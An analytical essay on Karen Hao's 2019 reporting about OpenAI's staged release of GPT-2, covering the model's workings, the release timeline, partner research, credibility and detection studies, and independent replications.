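# Karen Hao's Reporting on OpenAI's Staged Release of GPT-2 in 2019

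## GPT-2 and the four steps of its release

GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, which can therefore write text. OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that began as a non-profit, announced it on 14 February 2019. It withheld the full version, citing the danger of misuse, and published a much smaller one. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one on 5 November. Karen Hao, then a reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, explained the technology to general readers in February and returned to the release policy in August.

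The decision was unusual for the field. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research, reports that when researchers publish a paper, their colleagues expect them to release the code and trained model promptly alongside it, so that others can check the results and build on them.

### How the model works

GPT-2 rests on a simple exercise. The program takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the word which really came next gets a higher probability. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper that came with the announcement, treat the probability of a whole text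 as a product of such predictions:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here x is the text, s₁ to sₙ are its pieces in order, and each factor is the probability of one piece given everything before it. The pieces are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 50,257, and the model can use at most 1,024 of them at a time. To generate text, a user supplies an opening, and the program draws the next piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. For the long samples in the paper, the researchers limited each draw to the 40 most likely candidates, which keeps out the odder ones.

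OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from web pages linked in posts on Reddit, the discussion site. It kept only links with a score of at least three from other users, and removed duplicates and everything from Wikipedia. The resulting collection, called WebText, contained slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

Little of GPT-2's design was new. In its blog post of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI presented the model as a direct scale-up of GPT, its model of the previous year, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. The gains came mostly from scale. Without any training for the tests, GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of eight standard measures of word prediction. It did badly on more practical tasks. When Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after a news article to prompt a summary, the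 result barely outscored three sentences taken from the article at random. The model answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. Radford and colleagues judged its performance without task-specific training "still far from use-able" for practical purposes.

People were impressed by GPT-2's writing. In the example that Shevlane reproduces from the announcement, a person had typed two sentences of mock news reporting that scientists had found a herd of unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes and that the unicorns spoke perfect English. GPT-2 continued the text as a newspaper report. It named the animals "Ovid's Unicorn", mistakenly gave them four horns, and introduced a Dr. Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist at the University of La Paz. It quoted him several times and ended with his view that only DNA could settle whether unicorns descended from "a lost alien race". The prompt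 mentioned neither Pérez nor La Paz, but the model had learnt from its training text that a scientist working in the Andes might well have such a name and employer.

Radford and colleagues also labelled the sample as one picked from ten attempts. OpenAI estimated that the model produced reasonable samples about half the time for topics common on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and less often for technical subjects. It also listed typical failures, including repetition, sudden changes of topic and fires that burn under water. A person writing one fake article could discard the failures, but anyone hoping to run the model unattended would have had a harder time.

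### What OpenAI held back in February

OpenAI withheld the dataset, the training code, and the weights of the larger versions. Weights are the trained values of the parameters, and whoever has them can run the model without training it. Anyone else has to assemble similar text, write a training program, and pay for the computing. OpenAI published the paper, the smallest version with its weights, and "sampling code", the program that generates text from a model. The notes published with the code pointed readers to a folder of samples from the full model, so outsiders could read the full model's output but not generate any themselves.

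Shevlane reports that the code OpenAI published included some of what a person would need for training. This probably contradicts OpenAI's account less than it seems to, because code that runs a model must define the model's structure, and training code needs the same definition.

Radford and colleagues note that the small version was the same size as the original GPT, which OpenAI had already released in 2018. They also reserved the name "GPT-2" for the largest of their four models, whereas OpenAI later used it for all of them. A writer who reported in February that OpenAI "did not release GPT-2" and a later writer who reported that it released a small GPT-2 that month were therefore describing the same event.

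OpenAI named four malicious uses that it could imagine:

- misleading news articles
- impersonation of people online
- automated production of abusive or faked posts for social media
- automated spam and phishing, that is, messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money

These misuses were not new in kind, but OpenAI worried that such models, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, would make fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper. It also listed good uses, including writing assistants, better dialogue programs, translation and speech recognition.

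OpenAI called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where someone who discovers a flaw in a program tells its maker first and delays publication until a repair is ready. The comparison is loose because GPT-2 had no single flaw to repair, but a delay could give others time to prepare. OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and it conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work and publish their own version. It expected only to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

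### Four sizes in nine months

The February post contained no timetable. OpenAI promised only to "further publicly discuss this strategy in six months", and wrote in the notes with the code that it was "still considering release of the larger models". Shevlane describes the policy at this point as looking like "partial release".

OpenAI introduced the phrase "staged release" in May, in an update to the post, and defined it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The purpose was to let people study each version, discuss it and see the effects of its release before the next one came out. In later accounts, the plan dates from February. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the episode, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write that the laboratory "chose a staged release process" and count February as its first step.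 By November OpenAI was referring to "our original staged release plan". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a later survey of ways to publish AI systems, likewise describes a release in four sizes over nine months. The model was released in those stages, but OpenAI had not told the public in February that the full version would ever come out, which helps explain early reactions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Figure in early reports | Share of full model | Published with it |
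|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | 8% | Paper, sampling code, samples |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | 23% | Outputs of all four sizes, part of WebText, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | 50% | First version of the report, template for sharing agreements |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 1,542 million | 100% | Updated report, a stronger detector |

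The two columns of figures refer to the same models, whose parameters OpenAI had originally miscounted. In the notes with the code after the August release, OpenAI explained that "our original parameter counts were wrong due to an error", without saying what the error was. Articles from before August therefore give 117 and 345 million for the first two releases, and 762 million for the model that came out that month as 774 million. The shares are nearly the same in either set of figures. Most writers round the full model to 1.5 billion parameters. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported its release the same day.

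A model's size relative to the full version is a poor guide to its relative ability, though. In one test, Radford and colleagues had the models predict the last word of a passage, which a reader can do only with the help of the earlier sentences. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 46%, 55%, 60% and 63%. The version that OpenAI published in August had half the parameters of the full model but, on this test at least, performed nearly as well.

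For the May release, OpenAI argued that the second model carried a higher risk of misuse than the first but a substantially lower one than the full model, and that many others could already train an equally capable model. It also considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how soon others might publish copies, what uses had emerged, and how strong the demand was for beneficial uses, though it said it remained uncertain about some of these. At the same time, it published about 250,000 output samples for each model and setting, which let researchers work on detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, without access to the larger models' weights.

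The dataset never followed in full. The timeline that Solaiman and colleagues give lists only the portion of WebText from May.

### The research partners

The May update introduced a second mechanism, "partnership-based sharing", which let chosen outsiders study the two larger models before their public release. In August OpenAI named four partners. Cornell University was studying how readily people fall for disinformation written by a language model. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was examining how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was developing test inputs to reveal the model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin was measuring how well statistical methods detect GPT-2's output after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower body of text).

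Partners received the model under a legal agreement, access to a secure interface for generating text, or both. According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary of the terms, a partner could use the model only for approved internal research, could not share it or use it commercially, and had to update OpenAI every four weeks. The partner also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. It needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only for safety reasons. The terms limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

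These terms are understandable for a model whose leak would have ended the experiment. But they also gave OpenAI a say over the publication of evidence about its own product, and OpenAI meant to use that evidence in deciding on the next release. The method was also slow because each agreement took extensive negotiation. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard approach would fit every case. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms.

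### The reasons for the last two releases

In August, when its promised six-month discussion was due, OpenAI reported three lessons. The first was that coordination between laboratories was difficult but possible. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 by independently training an equivalent model, but nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size. The second was that people found synthetic text convincing, and the third was that such text was hard to detect. The last two are reasons for holding back, and OpenAI said the research on persuasion made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

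So Solaiman and colleagues give other reasons for publishing the 774 million version: there was little evidence of misuse, OpenAI had learned from its partners and from discussions about publication, and people had built useful things with the smaller versions, such as tools that complete code or correct grammar. OpenAI planned to release the full model "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774 million version gave it reason to change its plan.

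In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, and said it was completing the release to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". It added that publishing the weights would help detection research, and that Cornell's survey had found the full model's text only marginally more credible than that of the version already available. Solaiman and colleagues gave a blunter reason, which was that secrecy was no longer workable once the smaller models had been described and released, because motivated people could replicate the results anyway. OpenAI had admitted in February that some people could do this, and by November several groups had.

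It also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", based largely on monitoring public forums, including ones with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues found some talk there of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign of anyone writing the code, and the people who talked about misuse showed little technical understanding. Governments and well-funded criminal groups do not plan in public, so this kind of monitoring reveals much less about them than about amateurs. Yet the report describes highly skilled, well-resourced groups of that sort as the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse the model.

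## What Karen Hao reported

Karen Hao wrote two articles about GPT-2 in 2019. In February she explained the technology, and on 29 August she reported on OpenAI's release policy and what people in the field thought of it. According to her MIT Technology Review staff profile, *Karen Hao*, she covered AI, particularly its ethics and social impact, and wrote the magazine's AI newsletter, The Algorithm. She had previously been a reporter and data scientist at Quartz, a business news site, and an application engineer at a start-up that came out of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects.

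She also had some experience of how badly machines usually wrote. According to a list of AI stories from MIT Technology Review, she wrote in December 2018 about trying to teach a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to write the plots of Christmas films. It took a lot of work, and the plots were ridiculous. Her article appeared eight weeks before OpenAI published the unicorn story.

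### Which articles are hers

Hao's colleague Will Knight almost certainly wrote the magazine's first report on GPT-2, *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), published on the day of the announcement. An archived copy carries no byline, but the US-based Social Science Research Council names Knight as the author in an excerpt on its website, as does Flores Vivar (2019) in the journal *Doxa Comunicación*. A later reader could easily credit the story to Hao, because she and Knight covered the same field and had written an article together about the dangers of AI that January. The council dates the story 27 February, which may be when it added the excerpt.

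The attribution matters because readers could mistake a forecast in Knight's story for Hao's reporting. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Knight that people could use the technology for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, which Clark thought might take one or two years. Clark makes a rather different argument in Hao's August article.

The archived copy of that article, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), also lacks a byline, but in this case the evidence points to Hao. Her author page in the Spanish edition of MIT Technology Review lists what appears to be a translation, which likewise begins with the attention OpenAI attracted in February. The page also lists a later piece of hers about AI-made images, which opens with an OpenAI announcement from February "of last year", so she apparently returned to GPT-2 in 2020. Her known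 2019 coverage of the release ends in August, almost ten weeks before the full model came out.

### The February explainer

In *The technology behind OpenAI's fiction-writing, fake-news-spewing AI, explained* (2019), Hao told general readers that the technique behind GPT-2 was not new and that more training data had driven the advance. She quoted Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and explained how machines learn language.

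She was right about the technique, since OpenAI itself presented GPT-2 as a scaled-up version of its previous model. Her emphasis on data needs qualifying because OpenAI also enlarged the model, and the largest version of GPT-2 outperformed the smallest even though both were trained on the same text. Since OpenAI changed the data and the model size at the same time, we can't tell from its comparison with the previous year's model how much each contributed to the improvement.

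Knight, too, had emphasized data, writing that OpenAI had fed the system 45 million web pages. That was roughly the number of links OpenAI started with before it cut the collection to the about 8 million documents in WebText.

Hao's main point matters for the release policy. A laboratory that has invented a new method can hope to keep it to itself for a while. But if OpenAI had mostly used a known method on a larger scale, anyone with enough text and computing power could do the same, and withholding the model would at best delay them. OpenAI had acknowledged this in February. By August, when Hao returned to the subject, the ease of copying GPT-2 had become one of the main arguments against the policy.

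### The August article

Hao's second article appeared nine days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version and its report on the episode. She began by describing how researchers had been divided since February. Some thought OpenAI had taken a smart precaution, and others dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. Hao added that OpenAI had "firmly held" that this was an important experiment in how to handle high-stakes research. OpenAI had consistently called it an experiment, but it had also written in February that it was not sure the decision was right, so "firmly" suggests more confidence than it had expressed.

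She also called OpenAI a for-profit, which was a simplification. In March, it had set up a for-profit company controlled by the original non-profit.

Hao described the order of events more accurately than Solaiman and colleagues did in OpenAI's own report. She wrote that OpenAI "revised its stance" in May, when it adopted the phrase "staged release", whereas they treated the February release as the first step of a process that OpenAI had already chosen. She also correctly gave the sizes of the first three versions as 8%, roughly a quarter and half of the full model. Only her phrase "merely 8%" could mislead, because the first version was much closer to the full model in ability than in size.

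#### Code and weights

Hao used the word "code" three times for what OpenAI had held back or released. She wrote that OpenAI had been withholding "the full code", that it now saw more benefit in releasing "the most recent code", and that some researchers thought withholding the code was moot. In February, OpenAI had said it was "not releasing the trained model", which in practice means the weights. The program for generating text had been public since then, and the August release mainly added 774 million weights.

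The word "code" is an understandable choice, since most readers have some idea of what code is and few have heard of weights, but it makes the dispute harder to follow. The researchers who called the policy moot meant that OpenAI would gain little by withholding its weights once somebody else had trained a comparable model and published the weights. That argument makes little sense to a reader who thinks OpenAI was hiding a program.

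#### What she took from OpenAI's report

Hao reported that OpenAI found both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating because they had helped it understand and anticipate malicious uses. Her summary of OpenAI's conclusions is fair but somewhat optimistic. She did not mention that the research on persuasion had made OpenAI more cautious about releasing language models in general. She wrote that the full model "has still not been released", but not that OpenAI planned to release it within a few months.

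Hao wrote that, after careful monitoring, OpenAI "had not yet found any attempts of malicious use". OpenAI's own language was more guarded. Even in November, it said only that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. In the same statement, it acknowledged that it "cannot be aware of all threats", a passage quoted by the computer-security company Sophos (2019).

Hao's sentence is consistent with this, and "not yet found" reasonably describes a search that has turned up nothing. But the value of that result depends on how widely OpenAI searched, and Hao's readers had no way of knowing that it had mainly watched public forums.

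Hao summarized the Cornell study in one sentence, reporting that readers, on average, believed GPT-2's output to be genuine news nearly as often as they believed *New York Times* articles. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*, a commentary on research of this kind, adds that readers could identify grammatical or factual errors in machine-written text and still conclude that the story was authentic. GPT-2's known weaknesses therefore offered less protection against fake articles than one might have hoped.

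Hao listed code completion, help with grammar, and question-answering systems for medical assistance among the beneficial uses. People were still developing the medical systems, and the model had done badly on factual questions in OpenAI's own test, so it would have needed major additions to answer medical questions reliably.

### Five opinions of the policy

Hao then turned to the reactions, which she described as mixed, and quoted five people.

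Peter Eckersley, director of research at the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and other organisations concerned with the responsible use of AI, called the staged release "a useful experiment". Hao pointed out that OpenAI belonged to the Partnership, which matters when weighing his opinion. Eckersley thought the experiment was useful because the debate had revealed how many subtle things have to go right when people decide when and how to publish risky research. This is praise for the discussion more than for the decision, and someone who thought OpenAI should have published the full model in February could agree with it.

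Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, had recreated GPT-2 as an open-source model. Within days, Cohen's work had made OpenAI's statement that nobody had yet released a full-size model out of date. Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools available for identifying fake text "generated by these same models".

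OpenAI had partly addressed this with the output samples it had published since May. Samples show researchers what the model's writing looks like, but with the weights they can also calculate the probability the model would have assigned to each word of a suspicious text. OpenAI seems to have accepted at least some of Cohen's case, because in November it cited detection research as a reason for publishing the full model.

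Chip Huyen, a deep-learning engineer at the AI chip maker Nvidia, did not think a staged release was "particularly useful in this case because the work is ...". Hao had explained in February that GPT-2 owed its abilities to scale, so others who could afford that scale could build a similar model. "Very easily" may be a little strong, since the open copy came out six months after the announcement. But some groups had replicated the model and chosen not to publish it, so the delay reflects restraint as much as difficulty. Huyen also thought the episode might set a precedent, because people would now see staged release as an option.

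Hao wrote that Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, echoed this sentiment. Etzioni and Huyen agreed that a staged release could be useful, but they had different doubts about GPT-2. Huyen doubted whether delay could achieve anything with a model that others could copy. Etzioni applauded the intention to design a "thoughtful, gradual release process" but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His complaint was evidently about the publicity, since his own institute had used a staged release for its language model Grover.

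That remark is also the closest anyone quoted in the article comes to accusing OpenAI of a publicity stunt. Hao attributed that accusation to unnamed "others" at the start and quoted nobody who made it. The criticism in the rest of the article was therefore milder than the opening suggested.

Hao ended with Clark's argument that if researchers built artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), they would need many historical examples from their own field of how to handle high-stakes research. Where no examples existed, he said, "you have to generate [your own] evidence", and OpenAI was doing that.

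In February Clark had told Knight that OpenAI quickly discovered how easily the program produced malicious material, and that it was "trying to get ahead of this". That argument was about a particular danger that might arrive in a year or two, whereas the August argument was about practice for much more powerful systems. Clark did not invent the second argument after the event, since OpenAI had spoken of an experiment from the start. But if the purpose was to prevent a wave of machine-written propaganda, it matters a great deal whether GPT-2 could have caused one, while a rehearsal can be worthwhile even if GPT-2 was harmless.

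This makes Clark's August argument difficult to refute, which is partly a weakness. An example is valuable only if people draw the right lesson from it, and laboratories that remembered GPT-2 as a false alarm might take the next warning less seriously. Huyen's comment about precedent gives Clark some support, but it was a prediction made before OpenAI released the full model.

All five people Hao quoted worked in AI. She did not quote anyone who would have had to deal with misuse of the model, such as a moderator at a social network, or anyone from the four partner institutions. Those choices make sense for an article about publication norms in AI research, but the opinions are mostly about how researchers should behave, and readers can learn little from them about how much harm the model could do.

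### The headlines

The phrase "fake-news-spewing AI" appears in the headlines of both of Hao's articles. OpenAI had named misleading news as one of several possible misuses and had also listed good uses. Knight had reported that the researchers set out to build a general-purpose program for tasks such as translation and answering questions. The headlines described the program as if one possible misuse were its purpose. The phrase was particularly odd in August, because the article itself reported that OpenAI had found nobody attempting that misuse. The picture above that article showed John F. Kennedy giving a fake speech. GPT-2 produced only text, so it could have written the speech but not shown Kennedy giving it.

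Hao may not have chosen these words, as editors usually write the headlines. The magazine's editors seem to have had several headlines to choose from, at least for Knight's February news story. The web address that the Social Science Research Council gives for it contains what was probably an alternative headline, about a tool that generates fake news, bogus tweets and "plenty of gibberish". The published headline doesn't mention gibberish, although Knight wrote that the program produced it "a lot of the time". Knight ended with Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, who was less worried about deception because people can easily write fake news without AI. The Spanish edition of MIT Technology Review gave what appears to be a translation of Hao's August article a calmer headline, about the story of an AI that masters fake news and its impact on society.

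Hao probably wrote the first sentence of the August article herself, as reporters normally do. It described "a language model so good at generating fake news" that OpenAI decided not to release it. This is as alarming as the headline, and it omits the small version that OpenAI published on the same day in February. Hao mentioned that version two paragraphs later.

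## Tests of the danger and of the delay

OpenAI's policy rested on the factual assumptions that the full model was dangerous and that withholding it would gain time. If GPT-2 could do little harm, OpenAI had no urgent reason to withhold it, and withholding it would protect nobody if others could copy it within weeks. By the end of 2019 there was evidence on both assumptions, but the evidence about the delay was better.

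### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain ran the main tests of GPT-2 on readers. They gave the model the opening of a *New York Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to judge the results.

The methods appendix to the published study, *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), dates the first survey to 24 July 2019 and gives 125 readers per group. One group read the original *Times* story and the others read GPT-2's versions. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group had found the synthetic text credible, compared with 83% for the *Times* story. In November Solaiman and colleagues gave about 66% for the 355-million-parameter version and about 75% for the two larger versions, and called the larger versions' results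 statistically similar to the real story's. With 125 readers per group, each percentage has a margin of error of seven or eight points, so a ten-point gap between two groups is close to the smallest that such a survey can detect.

A person had also picked the most readable few of 20 or 25 attempts. This reasonably imitates a propagandist who uses the program to produce drafts, but it doesn't show what the model could do on its own.

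Kreps and McCain therefore ran another survey without hand-picking the stories, and reported the results in October. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and a program removed advertisements and similar unwanted text. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity. Kreps and McCain converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two could have been due to chance.

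The credibility results fit poorly with OpenAI's schedule. The step from 355 to 774 million parameters, which OpenAI took in August, raised credibility by more than three times as much as the final step in November, so anyone who mainly feared believable fake news should have worried more about the August release. Slightly more readers did give the full model top marks on all three questions, 19 of its 200 compared with 14 for the 774 million version. But Kreps and McCain surveyed the models one after another, so these differences may partly reflect who happened to answer.

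Many readers complained that they couldn't follow the story's logic. One pointed out that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but none said that a machine might have written it.

All the stories were based on a single article about a distant country, which few readers could check against their own knowledge. The October survey also gave no score for the genuine article, so we can't tell how far 6.91 falls below the score real journalism would get. A person who rates a story as credible in a paid survey may not have changed their mind about anything or shared the story.

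Grover, a language model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, gave more cause for concern. It had the same design and size as GPT-2, but it was trained only on news, and a user could specify the headline, the date and the publication to imitate. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) asked raters to score the trustworthiness of 100 articles from propaganda sites and 100 rewritten by Grover. The originals averaged 2.19 out of 3 and the rewrites 2.42. The raters were judging whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is largely a matter of style. Grover's imitations of ordinary news scored lower than real news, so the rewrites' higher score may partly reflect how badly propaganda sites write.

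OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute studied a narrower danger by fine-tuning GPT-2 on extremist writing from four ideologies. The model quickly took on the vocabulary and themes of each. They measured this by counting distinctive words and grouping texts by topic, because nobody has a good numerical score for ideology. The experiment showed that someone could turn a general model into a specialised one with modest effort. It couldn't show whether the output would persuade anyone, and a survey that might have begun to answer that question was still only planned.

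### Whether machines could catch it

Convincing fakes matter less if a platform can filter them out. For the November release, OpenAI built a detector from RoBERTa, an existing language model suited to analysing text rather than writing it. The detector recognised the full model's output with about 95% accuracy in a test on equal numbers of human and machine-written texts, each roughly 350 words long.

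An accuracy of 95% is much less impressive on a real network, where most posts come from people. Suppose that one post in a hundred is machine-written and that the detector correctly classifies about 95% of each kind. Among a million posts, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also wrongly flag 49,500 human-written posts, so about five out of six flagged posts would be written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would correctly flag 9,990 posts and wrongly flag only 990. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

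Detection would also be harder in real conditions than in the test. Solaiman and colleagues found that accuracy dropped to about 90% for texts of 70 words, and plenty of social media posts are shorter than that. The accuracy of a simpler detector, based on the frequency of words and word pairs, fell as the models grew, from 88% on the smallest version to 74% on the full one. Fine-tuning the models made detection even harder.

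The Middlebury researchers found one way around this, since a detector too weak to judge a single post may still help to expose a campaign. When they tested Grover's detector, it missed most of the text from their fine-tuned models but almost never flagged human writing. If such a detector flags even one or two percent of the posts from a network of accounts, investigators have good reason to look closer. Platforms can also examine who is posting, how fast and from where, as they already do with propaganda that people write.

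### Whether anyone misused it

OpenAI looked for misuse, mostly on public forums, and found a small number of explicit plans but no sign that anyone was carrying them out. Talk of misuse had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed the earlier interest to press coverage of the announcement. If they were right, the warning about GPT-2 had attracted some potential misusers to it. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

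OpenAI's search for misuse in the first six months provides very little evidence about the full model, since hardly anyone outside OpenAI had it. A better test began on 22 August, when a close equivalent became available for anyone to download. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse. That is mildly reassuring about amateurs, but it is a short time to build a disinformation campaign, let alone for someone else to discover one.

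### How long the copying took

Many researchers expected others to reproduce GPT-2 almost immediately. Shevlane quotes an assistant professor at New York University who was confident that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results "within a month or two".

Grover came first, in late May. The team had started in April, and training the largest version took two weeks. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, and his colleagues put the cost at $25,000 for computing and $10,000 for collecting the articles. They published the training code and the smaller versions, but sent the largest only to researchers who asked for it by email. The checks were light. Zellers told Shevlane that he would search for the person's name on Google.

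In June Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it. Jack Clark and two of the GPT-2 researchers spoke to him for an hour about possible misuse, but he still planned to publish. Then Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, told him that this particular model probably wouldn't do much harm, but that the important thing was for researchers to get used to caution before they built something truly dangerous. Leahy immediately changed his mind and kept his model private.

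By then it was clear that Leahy's copy was worse than even the small version OpenAI had published in February. His decision was therefore largely a gesture, as he acknowledged, and did not prolong the delay. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had trained the model on too little data.

The first public equivalent was OpenGPT-2, which Vanya Cohen and a fellow Brown student, Aaron Gokaslan, released on 22 August. On the usual measures of word prediction, it generally did slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the version with 774 million parameters. In September Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that let users choose the style and subject of the text. Critics had argued that GPT-2 was of little use to propagandists, partly because its output was hard to control, which was one of their main reasons. CTRL removed that obstacle and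 ended any doubt that comparable models were available. The Grover team then released its largest version because similar models were already public.

OpenGPT-2 appeared 189 days after OpenAI's announcement and 75 days before OpenAI released the full model. The prediction that copies would appear within a month or two was therefore wrong about public copies. It may have been right about private ones, since more than five groups had told OpenAI about theirs by August.

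### Who paid for the copies

Estimates of the cost of replicating GPT-2 vary, mostly because people count different things. Shevlane puts the computing for one training run at $25,000 to $50,000. Cohen and Gokaslan used about $500,000 worth of computing, but they trained ten models, and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought someone willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000.

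Google provided the students' computing free. Cohen and Gokaslan got theirs through a programme for researchers, and Leahy received computing worth around $43,000. Leahy had nearly abandoned his project because his machines had too little memory. Then Google's team asked him for feedback, heard what he was attempting and offered him a much larger system. The Grover and CTRL papers thank the same team. Gokaslan said Google had a commercial motive, because it wanted people to publish work that used its own chips. For a while, those chips were by far the easiest way to train a model like GPT-2. After Leahy had attracted attention, Google's team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly.

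OpenAI had thought mainly about coordinating with other laboratories. But the number of people who could copy GPT-2 also depended on Google, which supplied computing power and stood to gain from the copying. Neither staged release nor the research partnerships gave Google any reason to stop supplying it.

### Who waited, and what the delay achieved

Several companies did hold back. Hugging Face, which makes language software, said in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs limited its release in the same way. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code without the weights. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard withheld a model of 1.4 billion parameters trained for their work on detection.

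Some companies held back for reasons other than fear of the model. AI21 Labs thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news, but waited out of respect for colleagues who had considered the matter. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that getting ahead of OpenAI would have been unfair after borrowing so much from it, and that the company expected the full release soon anyway. According to an OpenAI employee, Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity. Courtesy and concern about publicity can delay a release for a few months, but they might not if a company had a valuable product to sell.

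Shevlane judges the staged release "a partial success". He estimates that it took four to seven months before a malicious person could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. The lower figure presumably refers to Grover, which a determined impostor might have obtained by email, and the higher to CTRL. The estimate seems about right to me for the public delay, but it doesn't measure how much safer anyone was. A state agency with its own engineers could have trained a model without waiting for a download, and Solaiman and colleagues accepted that staged release would mainly affect people with low or moderate skills and resources. OpenAI's monitoring had found such people discussing misuse but making no progress, so the delay worked best against those who seemed least likely to do serious harm.

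OpenAI and its partners used those nine months to carry out the credibility surveys and the extremism study and to develop the better detector. But after 22 August, withholding the model no longer kept the capability from anyone who could download and run OpenGPT-2.

### The arguments, tested

Zellers thought that withholding such models was the greater danger, because researchers who couldn't study them would have no defence ready when somebody else built one. His evidence was that Grover could identify its own articles with 92% accuracy, while the best other detectors managed 73%. Solaiman and colleagues replied that publishing a model also makes misuse possible and that no defence is impenetrable. Their own results also weakened the case for using a generator to detect its own writing, since RoBERTa was better at spotting GPT-2's text than a GPT-2 model of similar size. Grover's 92% also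 depended on having 5,000 examples from the model being detected. With only a few dozen or a few hundred, supplemented with text from a weaker version of Grover, accuracy was around 78%.

Defenders do gain something from the weights, however. OpenAI found that a detector trained on text generated with one setting did no better than chance on text generated with another, and someone with the weights can produce samples at any setting. This is a good argument for giving the model to researchers, but a weaker one for giving it to everybody. Shevlane asked Zellers how publishing a text generator with its detector differed from handing out machine guns and bulletproof vests. Zellers agreed that he wouldn't give everyone a machine gun, but said that researchers should be able to study them. In *Why We Released Grover* (2019), he suggested that reviewers might examine a smaller version of a risky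 model and vote on whether to publish the rest.

OpenAI's restrictions also encouraged the copying they were meant to delay. The Grover team had asked for access to GPT-2, but OpenAI offered only a demonstration, without the weights or any way to change how the program chose its words. The Brown students had also originally wanted to study GPT-2. Wider access for researchers might have reduced the motive to build a replacement, but each additional copy would have made a leak more likely.

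Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made a different case for openness in the magazine's article *OpenAI*, which urged the laboratory to publish its model. He distinguished technologies that destroy from technologies that deceive. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, but knowing about Photoshop makes people doubt a picture of Vladimir Putin riding a bear. He therefore argued that the best protection against machine-written text would be for everyone to know what it could do.

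The comparison has some force, but a forged photograph takes work each time, whereas a language model can produce thousands of articles. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Lowe, in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, explained that quantity matters because people are swayed by how many others around them seem to hold a view, even a senseless one. Someone who has learnt to doubt a single article may still be persuaded when many people seem to agree with it. Publicity also doesn't require publishing the weights, and withholding them brought GPT-2 a great deal of it. Zhang accepted that a short delay might sometimes be sensible, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date, which would have answered one of the more reasonable complaints about the February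 announcement.

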